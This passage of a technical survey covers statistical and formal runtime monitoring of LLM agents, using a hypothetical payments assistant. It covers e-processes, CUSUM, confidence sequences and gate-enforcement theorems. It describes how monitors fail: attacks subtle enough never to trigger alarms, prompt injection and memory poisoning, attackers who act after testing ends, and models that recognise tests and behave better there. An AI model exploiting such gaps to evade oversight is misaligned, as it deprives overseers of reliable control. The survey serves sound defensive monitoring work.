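If the classifiers are exact, the quantity in the third step equals the ratio of the two probabilities in Wald's test, by Bayes' rule. The monitor could then use 1/α as its threshold and skip the fourth step. If the probabilities are estimated, the bets may not be fair. Suppose the checker flags 5% of healthy steps in the recorded runs, but the true rate is 8%. The monitor still multiplies the evidence by 4 at each flag, and close to 20% of healthy runs eventually reach the threshold of 20.

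The fourth step repairs this with a calculation similar to the conformal one for a run's highest score. The conformal threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below α only on average over calibration sets. Sadhuka and colleagues choose a stricter threshold, which keeps the rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. When α and δ are both 5%, this requires at least 59 successful runs, compared with 19 for the conformal version. Like the conformal guarantee, this one holds however poor the classifiers are, but only if new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

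#### Results by task

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of maths problems and general questions, using older agents, some based on Claude Sonnet 4. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six. The table shows how well each verifier separated successful from failed runs, and whether false alarms also stayed within the limit when 1/α replaced the calibrated threshold. The 1/α threshold was lowered at random at the last step, which Ville's theory permits.

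| Task | Verifier's AUC | Limit kept with 1/α? |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.70 | Yes |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.69 | No |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 0.65 | No |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 0.62 | No |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.60 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 0.59 | No |

On HotpotQA, with the false alarm rate limited to 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 31% of successful ones. Raising an alarm whenever the verifier put the chance of success below 40% caught 84% of failing runs but raised false alarms on 60% of successful ones. A calibrated threshold on the verifier's raw score caught only 36% of failing runs.

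A limit of 40% would be far too high for interrupting customers' payments. It makes more sense for saving computation, where the developer can restart a stopped run. On MATH, the agent solved 57% of the problems without a monitor. With E-valuator, it solved 49% and used 84% as many tokens.

Stopping runs when a verifier's raw score is low doesn't limit false alarms, even if the score is an accurate probability of success. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. About half of the runs that would succeed are in the first group, so a monitor that stops every run with less than a 1% chance of success stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

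### A single threshold on the score

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm when the verifier's current score falls below a fixed threshold. They used labelled runs to choose this threshold so that it gave either the average or the high-probability guarantee. They tested E-valuator with both its calibrated threshold and a threshold of 1/α.

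On maths problems, the 1/α version exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% when Mistral-7B solved the problems. The other monitors stayed within their limits, and the simple threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator when both had the high-probability guarantee. E-valuator caught the most failures in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the simple threshold caught the most in a dataset of harmful single replies. The simple threshold also raised its correct alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution on maths problems.

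That last comparison favours the simple monitor somewhat. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures that each monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in a run looks slower. Even so, the result differs from the one on HotpotQA, where a threshold on the raw score did badly. The verifier may explain the difference, since combining its latest score with earlier ones adds little if the latest score already sums up the run well.

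The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. Replacing the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, reduced the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% limit from over 90% to about 50%. A firm with a limited budget should probably spend it on a better verifier before building a more elaborate test.

### Testing a barrier certificate during a run

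Engineers sometimes prove a system safe before deployment, and a sequential test can check whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold. One such proof uses a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* that assigns a number to each state of the system. It must meet three conditions:

- *B* is never negative.
- *B* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of *B* after the next step is no higher than its current value.

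If *B* starts at 0.02, the system has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe. For the system to become unsafe, *B* would have to grow to at least 50 times its initial value. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1/50 chance of ever growing that much.

Developers often use a neural network to learn *B* from data, so the third condition may not hold in states the data didn't cover, or may stop holding when the environment changes. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test this condition during the run. Their null hypothesis is that *B* doesn't rise on average. At each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ before it observes the change in *B*, then multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ × (change in *B*). With a stake of 5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the evidence by 1.1, and a fall to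 0.08 multiplies it by 0.9. The monitor raises the stake when *B* has been rising steadily and sets it to zero when the recent trend is downward. It needs no labelled runs, because the null hypothesis comes from the certificate.

In simulations with valid certificates and a 5% limit, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any of 1,000 starting states. A disturbance added after 100 steps then invalidated one certificate. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the starting states, but a simpler monitor that tracks only how much *B* has grown since the start exceeded 5% from only 18% of them.

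They also tried the method on a robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands, and the monitor locked the arm when it raised an alarm. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor and in 19 with it. It completed the task in only 12 of the faulty runs without the monitor and in 10 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

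A robot arm's position is a natural input for *B*, but developers of a language-model agent would first have to summarise its context without losing the details that make a violation more likely. ProbGuard's yes-or-no questions address this problem.

### Failing runs that set off no alarm

Like the conformal limit, Ville's inequality limits only the probability of a false alarm. In the checker example, the probability that a failing run sets off the alarm depends heavily on how long the run lasts.

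| Length of failing run | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 6% |
| 10 steps | 26% |
| 20 steps | 53% |
| 50 steps | 89% |

A subtler attack is even harder to catch. If the checker flags only 10% of the steps in such a run, the evidence falls on average, because the unflagged steps together lower it more than the flagged steps raise it. About four in ten of these runs would never set off the alarm, however long they lasted.

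The firm can prepare for both attacks by betting half of its initial stake on a flag rate of 20% and half on 10%, and adding the winnings together. Ramdas and colleagues call this the method of mixtures, and the combined bet is still fair. To set off the alarm on its own, either half must now multiply its money by 40 instead of 20. An ordinary failing run therefore takes about five more steps on average to set off the alarm, while the subtler one is certain to set it off eventually, after roughly 180 steps.

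If the checker flagged half of the steps in failing runs and still only 5% in healthy ones, the alarm would come sooner, after about five steps on average.

If the firm needs an explicit limit on missed alarms, it can reverse the hypotheses so that the null hypothesis is that the run is failing, as Sadhuka and colleagues suggest in a footnote. The monitor then treats every run as suspect until the evidence refutes this. With the example's numbers, at most 5% of failing runs are cleared. But a healthy run can't be cleared before its 18th step, so the monitor would flag every session with fewer steps. Schirmer and colleagues instead limit missed alarms by using unsafe runs to choose their single threshold. This kept the share of wrong maths solutions that the monitor missed within the chosen limit, but it caused many false alarms when the limit was strict.

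Neither approach limits both errors at once. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes tests of two competing hypotheses, the model's and the auditor's. For the payments assistant, the firm could run one test against "healthy" and another against "failing", each with its own error limit. Some short runs would end without a verdict, and the firm would have to decide how to handle them.

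### Alarms that refute the wrong hypothesis

An alarm is evidence against the null hypothesis the designer wrote, which may differ from what the firm cares about. In the simulation by Cao and colleagues with the added disturbance, 47% of runs set off an alarm, but none of them became unsafe. The alarms correctly indicated that the certificate no longer held, but an operator would have been wrong to read them as predictions of an accident.

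*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses an e-process to decide when a language model has written enough to answer a question. The guarantee limits how often the model stops too early, but it doesn't cover whether the answer is true. Even after the researchers added a separate check for correctness, 10.9% of the answers were wrong.

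An update to the assistant can make the null hypothesis false for healthy runs, just as it disrupted the monitor that relied on verification rates. The firm can guard against small changes by testing a wider null hypothesis, such as any flag rate up to 8%. With that limit, a flag multiplies the evidence by only 2.5, and a failing run needs about 42 steps on average instead of 21.

A change in the judge is harder to recognise because it can look the same as a change in the agent. Li uses a fixed set of 200 human-labelled items to tell the two apart. After every five new items, the current judge rescores one item from this set, and a second e-process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed. A change in the agent can't affect these old items, so an alarm from the second test indicates that the judge has changed.

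In one experiment, Li gave the judge stricter scoring instructions, which made the product appear to get worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 simulated streams. After an alarm about the product, it waited for up to 300 more items before attributing the change, so that the second test had time to catch up. Accuracy also depends on the number of labelled items and how often the judge rescores them. In a separate experiment with 50 labelled items and one rescoring for every 20 new items, the method wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 streams.

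### Evidence that comes too late

In the checker example, two flags bring the evidence only to 16, so the alarm can't go off before step 3. If a hijacked assistant emails a customer's records to an attacker at step 2, the alarm can't go off in time to prevent it. Cao and colleagues saw the same problem with the robot. In some runs the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

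They tried to speed up detection by lowering the threshold at the start of the run and raising it later. In their robot test, this version had 19 unsafe runs, compared with 40 under a constant threshold, but the guaranteed limit on false alarms rose from 10% to about 27%. Cao and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable in general. If the threshold drops below 1/α at any step, some valid evidence process has a false-alarm rate above α.

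An attack in the middle of a run takes longer to detect because the evidence falls during the healthy steps before it. After 40 healthy steps with two flags, the evidence is about 0.02. If a web page then hijacks the assistant, the alarm takes about 48 more steps on average instead of 21. The monitor can avoid this extra delay by resetting the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is the idea behind CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. However, the limit of 5% per run then no longer holds, because every healthy run would eventually set off a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, the monitor instead guarantees that a healthy run lasts at least 1,000 steps on average before a false alarm, while a hijacked run needs roughly 50 steps to reach the threshold.

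Irreversible actions need a different kind of check. A single unapproved payment breaks R1, so a monitor with a complete log doesn't need to accumulate evidence. For an email that may disclose personal data, the firm can have a stronger judge examine the message before it is sent, or hold it until the reversed test has cleared the session, which takes at least 18 steps with the example's checker.

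## What can a monitor establish about how often an agent breaks a rule?

R7 requires that fewer than one run in a thousand breaks R1, and a single run gives almost no evidence about whether R7 holds. More runs give better evidence but never certainty, because R7 concerns the probability distribution that the runs come from and the firm sees only a sample. Even an assistant that breaks R1 in half of its runs could produce 3,000 clean runs in a row, though this is extremely unlikely. The firm can, however, use a procedure that has at most a 5% chance of confirming R7 if R7 is false.

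### The number of clean runs

The betting method from the previous section works here too. The null hypothesis is now "the rate of violations is at least *p*", and the gambler bets all the money on each run being clean. A clean run multiplies the money by 1/(1 − *p*), and a violation loses everything. If the rate is exactly *p*, the expected multiplier is (1 − *p*) × 1/(1 − *p*) + *p* × 0 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting amount.

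After *n* clean runs, the gambler has 1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ. This reaches 20 when *n* is ln 20 divided by −ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 20 is about 3, and −ln(1 − *p*) is about *p* when *p* is small, the firm needs about 3/*p* clean runs.

| Limit on the violation rate | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 (R7) | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Medical statisticians know this calculation as the "rule of three". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to public safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%. The largest benchmark in the review has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 0.14%, so even a perfect score on it couldn't establish a rate below one in a thousand.

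Small samples give much looser bounds on the failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers operators who let an agent act without approval after ten clean actions. Ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%.

In a sandbox, the firm can need fewer runs if it concentrates on those that are more likely to break the rule. Suppose one run in a hundred opens a hostile page, and one in a hundred of those leads to an unapproved payment. Direct sampling then finds one violation in 10,000 runs on average. If the firm saves each run that has just opened a hostile page and continues it 100 times, it finds about one violation for every 100 runs it starts. Counting each continuation as a hundredth of a run keeps the estimated rate correct on average. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method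 of this kind that chooses which unfinished texts to continue based on the model's internal representations. A firm that rents its model through an API usually has no access to these representations.

### What to do about observed violations

If the gambler always stakes everything, a single violation reduces the evidence to zero, and later clean runs can't restore it. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit in R7. The chance of 2,995 clean runs in a row is then 22%, so the test will probably fail to confirm R7 even though it is true. Restarting the test after every violation would let an assistant that breaks R7 pass sooner or later.

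The gambler can stake less, for example by betting on a rate of 1 in 2,000 against the null hypothesis that the rate is at least 1 in 1,000. A clean run then multiplies the money by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and a violation multiplies it by 0.0005/0.001, or ½. Without violations, the money reaches 20 after 5,987 runs, twice as many as before. Each violation adds about 1,385 runs to the number needed.

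| True violation rate | Full stake: chance of confirming R7 | Smaller stake: average runs to confirm R7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5,987 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | about 7,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | about 19,500 |

The firm can also apply this test to every possible rate *p* at once, always betting on *p*/2, and discard each rate when the evidence against it reaches 20. After *n* runs with *k* violations, the highest remaining rate is about (6 + 1.4*k*)/*n*. With two violations in 10,000 runs this is 0.09%, just low enough to confirm R7. The firm has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding the true rate, however often it checks. A range with this guarantee is called a *confidence sequence*. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs such sequences for the average of any quantity with known limits, including scores and yes-or-no outcomes.

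When violations are rare, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, has a margin of √(ln 20 / (2*n*)) at 95% confidence, where *n* is the number of runs. The firm would need about 1.5 million runs to reduce this margin to 0.1 percentage points, and even then the bound would be valid for only one check. The margin is so wide because the inequality allows for outcomes that vary as much as coin tosses, and rare violations vary far less.

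For R5, the firm must also allow for the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses 20% of violations, a true rate of 0.1% looks like 0.08%, and the number of clean runs needed rises from 2,995 to 3,744. The firm must know the miss rate to make this correction.

### Letting an auditor choose the next test

A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate in one kind of run. Suppose refunds make up 4% of runs, and the assistant breaks R1 in 2% of those runs but never in others. The overall rate is 0.08%, so R7 holds, but customers who ask for refunds face a rate 20 times R7's limit.

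Auditors often look for such problems by choosing each test after seeing the earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* shows what they can conclude. The model's hypothesis is that the system meets a given standard in every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases. The auditor's hypothesis is that, within *m* tests, the auditor's strategy will settle on groups in which the system does not meet that standard.

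The auditor can quickly refute the hypothesis that the model meets the standard if failures are frequent in some group. Suppose the standard is a violation rate of at most 0.1% in every group, and the auditor bets that the rate is 10% for refunds to new accounts. Each violation multiplies the evidence by 100 and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.9, so one violation within the first 16 runs is enough to refute the hypothesis.

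In a simulation with science questions, an auditor told in advance which group was weak needed only 15 to 25 observations. The researchers also audited a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators in 88% of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of fact. An automated auditor that wasn't given these figures learned to concentrate on the weak types.

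Showing that a system has passed takes longer. Before the *m*th test, no valid procedure can refute the auditor's hypothesis with a probability above its permitted error rate, because the auditor may still find a failing group. After that test, the firm would need about 3,000 more clean runs to meet a standard of 0.1%. A pass is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists. In the simulations, auditors who divided their samples equally among the known groups often passed systems that had a failing group.

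### Labelling the most informative cases

An adaptive audit can't estimate the overall rate in R7, because the auditor picks difficult cases. *CELEUS* (2026) also favours some cases but corrects for this. It estimates a model's average error rate on a fixed pool of cases when labels are expensive, as they would be if people had to check emails for R5.

A cheaper model first guesses the outcome of every case. CELEUS then randomly picks cases to label, favoring those where the guess is likely to be wrong. If one case is ten times as likely to be picked as another, a wrong guess on it counts a tenth as much. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the guesses are poor, although poor guesses increase the number of labels needed. For each possible value *v*, CELEUS tests the hypothesis that the average error rate in the pool is *v*, and its confidence interval contains the values it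 hasn't rejected.

On three benchmarks, CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method to get an interval five percentage points wide. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it needed 3,242 labels instead of 8,144. The earlier method Cer-Eval used the same labels both to group the cases and to calculate the interval. In a simulation designed to expose the problem with this reuse, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

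An interval of five percentage points is far too wide for R7. Labeling more runs wouldn't narrow it enough, because CELEUS uses Hoeffding's inequality to extend its result from the pool to future cases. With a pool of 10,000 runs, this adds a margin of 1.5 percentage points in each direction, even if people label every run. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take a pool of about 2.2 million runs. The margin isn't needed if the firm only wants to know how many of last month's emails broke R5.

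### Limiting violations among released outputs

A firm may care only about the outputs it releases. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, give the example of a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses and guidelines. The hospital's model reports a confidence score with each answer, and the hospital withholds answers with low scores.

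The method tests 15 possible thresholds for the score. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that at least 5% of the answers it would release fail the check. The method always uses the most permissive threshold whose null hypothesis it has rejected, and releases nothing until it has rejected one. With high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays below 5% plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers.

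In 480 simulated streams of questions from eight fields, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. The limits in the main comparison ranged from 5% to 25%, and the method released 53% of answers on average. It also stayed within its limits in 100 streams based on models that kept training between rounds. When Khosravi and Huo put the questions in deliberately unfavourable orders, the method again stayed within its limits in all 160 streams, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts their claim that it released answers in every setting.

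The method would be very slow at the limit in R7 because it chooses its stakes from the average margin of safety so far, which can't be larger than the limit. By the paper's formulas, at a limit of one in a thousand and an error rate of 5%, it would need about six million clean outputs in a row before it released anything. With full stakes it would need about 6,200. The guarantee also assumes a check that always gives the same answer for the same output. R5 would require fallible judges, which Khosravi and Huo leave to future work.

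### Detecting a change after an update

The firm should start a new test whenever it updates the assistant, because clean runs of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Confirming R7 takes at least 2,995 runs, so a firm that has 300 runs a day and updates the assistant every week would never finish.

Some changes happen without the firm knowing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users' prompts, the model, the tools and the documents the system retrieves. A firm can test whether the model behind an API has changed at all. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this with a small number of queries. But a change in the model may leave the violation rate the same or even lower it.

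The idea of tracking a deployed model's risk with a test that ignores harmless changes goes back to *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021). Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper limit for the error rate before deployment and a confidence sequence for the rate afterwards. They raise an alarm when the lower end of that sequence exceeds the earlier limit by more than a set tolerance. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, moving and distorting the digits looked to a human like the mildest change but harmed the model most.

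When the error rate drifts, their test tracks its average since deployment, which can hide a recent rise. Suppose the assistant breaks R1 in 0.05% of its first 10,000 runs and in 0.5% of runs after an unnoticed update. The average doesn't exceed 0.1% until 1,250 runs after the update, so the null hypothesis remains true until then. To avoid this, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any of them does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, by a theorem that Gary Lorden proved in 1971.

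CUSUM illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and delay. This method, described in the previous section, resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Suppose the normal violation rate is 0.1% and the monitor tests for a rise to 1%. Each violation then multiplies the evidence by 10, and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.991.

| Alarm threshold | Average runs before a false alarm | Average delay after a rise to 1% |
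|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 1,000 | about 490 runs |
| 10,000 | at least 10,000 | about 650 runs |
| 100,000 | at least 100,000 | about 815 runs |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore increases the delay by only about two thirds. But the assistant breaks R1 about five times before the alarm at the lowest threshold and about eight times at the highest. Smaller rises take much longer to detect. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, even a monitor tuned to exactly this rise takes close to 30,000 runs at the highest threshold.

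The evidence falls on average if the actual rise is much smaller than the one the monitor bets on, as with the subtler attack in the previous section. For the monitor in the table, this happens when the rate is below about 0.39%. The firm can again avoid it by spreading its stake over several possible rates.

Later work has reduced the delay and the need for labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a method whose expected delay is shorter when risk rises more. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) removed the need for labels after deployment, but their guarantee depends on hard-to-check assumptions about the model that fills in the missing labels.

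In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true labels with many from another model, using the true ones to correct the other model's errors. They tested this on a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its average error rate exceeded the limit at step 280. With one true label and 15 model-generated ones per step, the alarm came at around step 500, compared with step 530 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Better labelling models brought the alarm forward to about step 450. The default limit on false alarms in these experiments was 25%, and a stricter limit would have made the delays longer.

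### Runs that share a memory

Suppose the assistant keeps notes between sessions. In 10% of deployments, an early attack plants a false rule about approvals in these notes, and every run then breaks R1, while no run breaks it in the other deployments. The overall rate is 10%, a hundred times the limit in R7. Yet a firm that tests a single deployment has a 90% chance of seeing 2,995 clean runs and wrongly confirming R7 for all deployments, when the test is supposed to keep the chance of that error to at most 5%.

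The guarantee still holds for a narrower claim. Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a test of this kind doesn't need independent runs. It only requires that, under the null hypothesis, the probability of a violation in each run is at least *p*, given all the earlier runs. In the example, this probability drops to zero after the first clean run. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that this deployment keeps breaking R1 in at least 0.1% of its runs, but it doesn't show how often other deployments break R1, or how often this one would if somebody changed the notes.

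To restore the guarantee, the firm can start each test run with fresh notes or treat each deployment as one observation. In the second case, the firm would need 29 clean deployments to show that fewer than 10% are compromised, and 2,995 to show that fewer than 0.1% are. If several assistants write to the same memory, one planted note can affect them all, so the firm has to count them as one deployment.

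### Users and attackers who adapt

Confidence sequences like those of Podkopaev and Ramdas remain valid when the violation rate changes over time, but they bound only the average rate so far. If attackers find a new trick, the bound on earlier runs is still correct but may be useless for predicting future violations.

An attacker who knows when testing ends can wait until then to change the system's behaviour. Singh proves that if the attacker does this and keeps access after the test, no statistical test can limit the damage without also rejecting healthy systems. A stricter test needs more trials and doesn't remove this limit. Showing that a violation rate of 45% hasn't risen by one percentage point takes about 23,000 trials on average with Singh's error limits, and the result doesn't cover the period after the test.

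The firm can partly repair this by continuing to monitor and permanently withdrawing permission when an alarm goes off. Singh shows that if a monitor spreads its stake over many possible rates, the number of excess violations grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of runs, even if the attacker can see the evidence. If the monitor bets on a single rate, the excess may grow in proportion to the number of runs, because the attacker can keep the rate just below the level at which evidence builds up. For a normal rate of 0.1%, however, Singh's formula allows more than 1,100 excess violations in 10,000 runs, so the result is more useful for common faults than for rare ones like those in R7.

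The firm's own decisions can also change the rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that when an operator stops reviewing an agent after enough approved actions, the operator has only measured the failure rate with review and now needs the rate without it. The firm could first remove review for a small, random share of low-value payments and start a new test on those.

### Agents that recognise a test

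The UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models can increasingly recognise tests. If the assistant can do so, the bound still holds for its behaviour in tests but not in deployment. More test runs don't help, because an assistant that never breaks R1 in a test but does so in 1% of real runs would pass any number of test runs.

The firm can fix this by counting violations in real runs. For R1, the monitor can check every payment in the log, so the firm needs no separate test. For R5, people can't read every email, but the firm can pick runs for review at random after they have ended. The assistant can't know during a run whether the firm will pick it, so it can't behave better only in the runs that people review. However, any violations counted this way are real. If the true rate is 1%, an assistant will make about 30 unapproved payments in 3,000 real runs unless something stops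 it sooner.

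## Can a monitor prevent a violation as well as report it?

A monitor for R1 can recognise an unapproved payment with certainty, but if it detects the payment from the log, the money has already gone. To prevent the violation, it must be a gate, meaning a monitor that can check a proposed payment and block it before the assistant sends it. Every gate has limits on what it can control. For example, the firm can stop the assistant from sending a payment, but it can't make the bank confirm one.

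### Halting the agent

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed the simplest kind of enforcement, in which a monitor watches a program's steps and terminates the program just before it breaks the policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three parts:

1. The monitor sees one run at a time, so the policy must be a requirement on single runs. This excludes R6 and R7.
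2. The program might stop at any moment. If a prefix would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor must prevent it, even if a later step could have put things right.
3. A monitor that rejects a run must do so after finitely many steps.

Together, these conditions mean that every violation has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property. R3 conflicts with the second condition. A run that stopped right after a payment would violate R3, so the monitor would have to forbid all payments, including those the bank would have confirmed a moment later.

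A halting monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. It can enforce R4 by stopping the assistant before it takes a tenth step without a confirmation. If the deadline is ten minutes instead of ten steps, R4 is still a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it because halting the assistant doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource.

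Instead of terminating the program, a monitor could refuse a step and let the program try another. Schneider shows that adding this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. A monitor that always had to let the program continue would enforce fewer policies. For example, nine steps after an unconfirmed payment, any further step by the assistant breaks R4, so the monitor has to make the assistant wait.

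A firm can sometimes replace an unenforceable requirement with a stricter safety property. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and a machine with two states can enforce this rule. The sixth section gives a similar rule as an option for R6, which blocks every reply after the assistant has opened another customer's file.

### Holding actions back

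A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study *edit automata*, which can suppress an action and insert it again later. They require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that its output always satisfies the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves runs that already comply. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce most policies by blocking every action.

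Suppose the confirmation in R3 comes from the customer, who can give it before the money moves. When the assistant makes a payment, an edit automaton simulates it but holds back the real payment, along with everything the assistant does next. Once the customer confirms, the automaton releases these actions in their original order. If the customer never confirms, the payment is never sent. R3 holds in both cases, even though no monitor can reach a verdict on R3 from a finite prefix.

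Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for *infinite renewal properties*, provided that a program can check whether a finite run complies and that doing nothing counts as compliant. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes would be acceptable as complete runs. Each time the run reaches such a prefix, the automaton can release the actions it is holding. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so is the rule that any non-empty run must eventually include an audit.

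R3 is a renewal property if one confirmation covers all open payments, but not if each payment needs its own. Suppose the assistant always makes the next payment before the customer confirms the previous one: pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, and so on. The customer eventually confirms every payment, so the run complies. But at least one payment is always open from the first event on, so the automaton never releases anything. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern for a program that opens and closes files or other resources.

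The method also fails if an action must take effect before the monitor can determine whether it was acceptable. If the bank sends the confirmation only after receiving the payment, an automaton that holds the payment will wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues mention email as another case, since a monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the recipient's answer, and then suppress the message.

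### When actions cannot be undone

Ray's enforcement theorem, from July 2026, covers gates that must decide immediately. When the assistant proposes an action, the gate allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. It can't take back an action it has allowed. Its decision can depend on which actions have already taken effect and on the verdicts of a fixed set of judges, which the theorem assumes are always right.

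A prefix is *permitted* if it is not bad, meaning that some continuation still satisfies the policy. The theorem applies to any policy that at least one run satisfies. A gate can enforce such a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise its permitted prefixes. For a gate that can run any program, the second condition means that the set of permitted prefixes is decidable, as discussed in the second section. Ray also considers more limited gates, which have finitely many control states, a few registers for storing data, and counters.

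One direction of the proof constructs the gate. The gate tracks the prefix of actions that have taken effect, and blocks a proposed action if and only if the action would make that prefix bad. Blocking leaves the prefix unchanged, so the prefix never becomes bad. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. It is also transparent, because a compliant run never contains a bad prefix and the gate never blocks its actions.

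The other direction starts with a gate that is sound and transparent, and shows that its policy must be a safety property:

1. Suppose it isn't. Then some run *x* violates the policy without ever having a bad prefix. For R3, *x* could be a payment followed by an endless series of mailbox searches.
2. Let the assistant propose the actions of *x* one by one. Each prefix of *x* is also the beginning of some compliant run. By transparency, the gate must allow every action in that compliant run.
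3. At each step of *x*, the gate has the same information as in the corresponding compliant run, so it makes the same decision and allows the action.
4. The gate therefore allows all of *x*, which violates the policy. This contradicts soundness.

The gate can also recognise the permitted prefixes, by the same argument as for the exact monitor in the second section.

The fourth step requires a stronger definition of soundness than Ray's, which requires only that the gate let no bad prefix through. R3 has no bad prefixes, so under that definition a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing it. The proof works if soundness means that every infinite run the gate lets through satisfies the policy.

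With R3, the gate must either block or allow the first payment. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have arrived. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, it can't take the money back. An edit automaton avoids this choice by holding the payment, but it can't do this when actions are irreversible.

Letting the gate make random decisions doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce. The gate must still allow each action of a compliant run with probability 1, so it also allows all of *x* with probability 1. Letting the gate substitute actions doesn't enlarge the set either, but it can make enforcement less disruptive. For example, the gate could replace an unapproved payment with a request for approval.

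For the payments firm, the theorem means that a gate can enforce R1, and can enforce R4 if its deadline is measured in steps. No gate of this kind can enforce R2, because blocking actions can't make the assistant file a report. A gate for R5 is only as reliable as its judge.

### Policies that count

Suppose the firm allows at most €2,000 in payments per recipient per day. A gate can enforce this exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and date. It needs a trusted clock to supply the date, but it never has to reset a total because each date has its own.

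A mistake in writing a policy could leave it unable to block anything, so the firm might want to check for this before deploying it. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this check for all policies that use two counters they can increment, decrement and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so for any program there is a policy that simulates one step of it at each event and forbids the event at which the program would halt. This policy can block an event if and only if the program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. A gate could still enforce the policy, because it only has to simulate one step at each event.

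For spending caps, the question is decidable with a polynomial amount of memory, which puts it in PSPACE. The counters may only go up, the policy may compare them only with fixed numbers, and a payment to one recipient may affect only that recipient's total. Two observations then reduce the infinitely many possible situations to finitely many:

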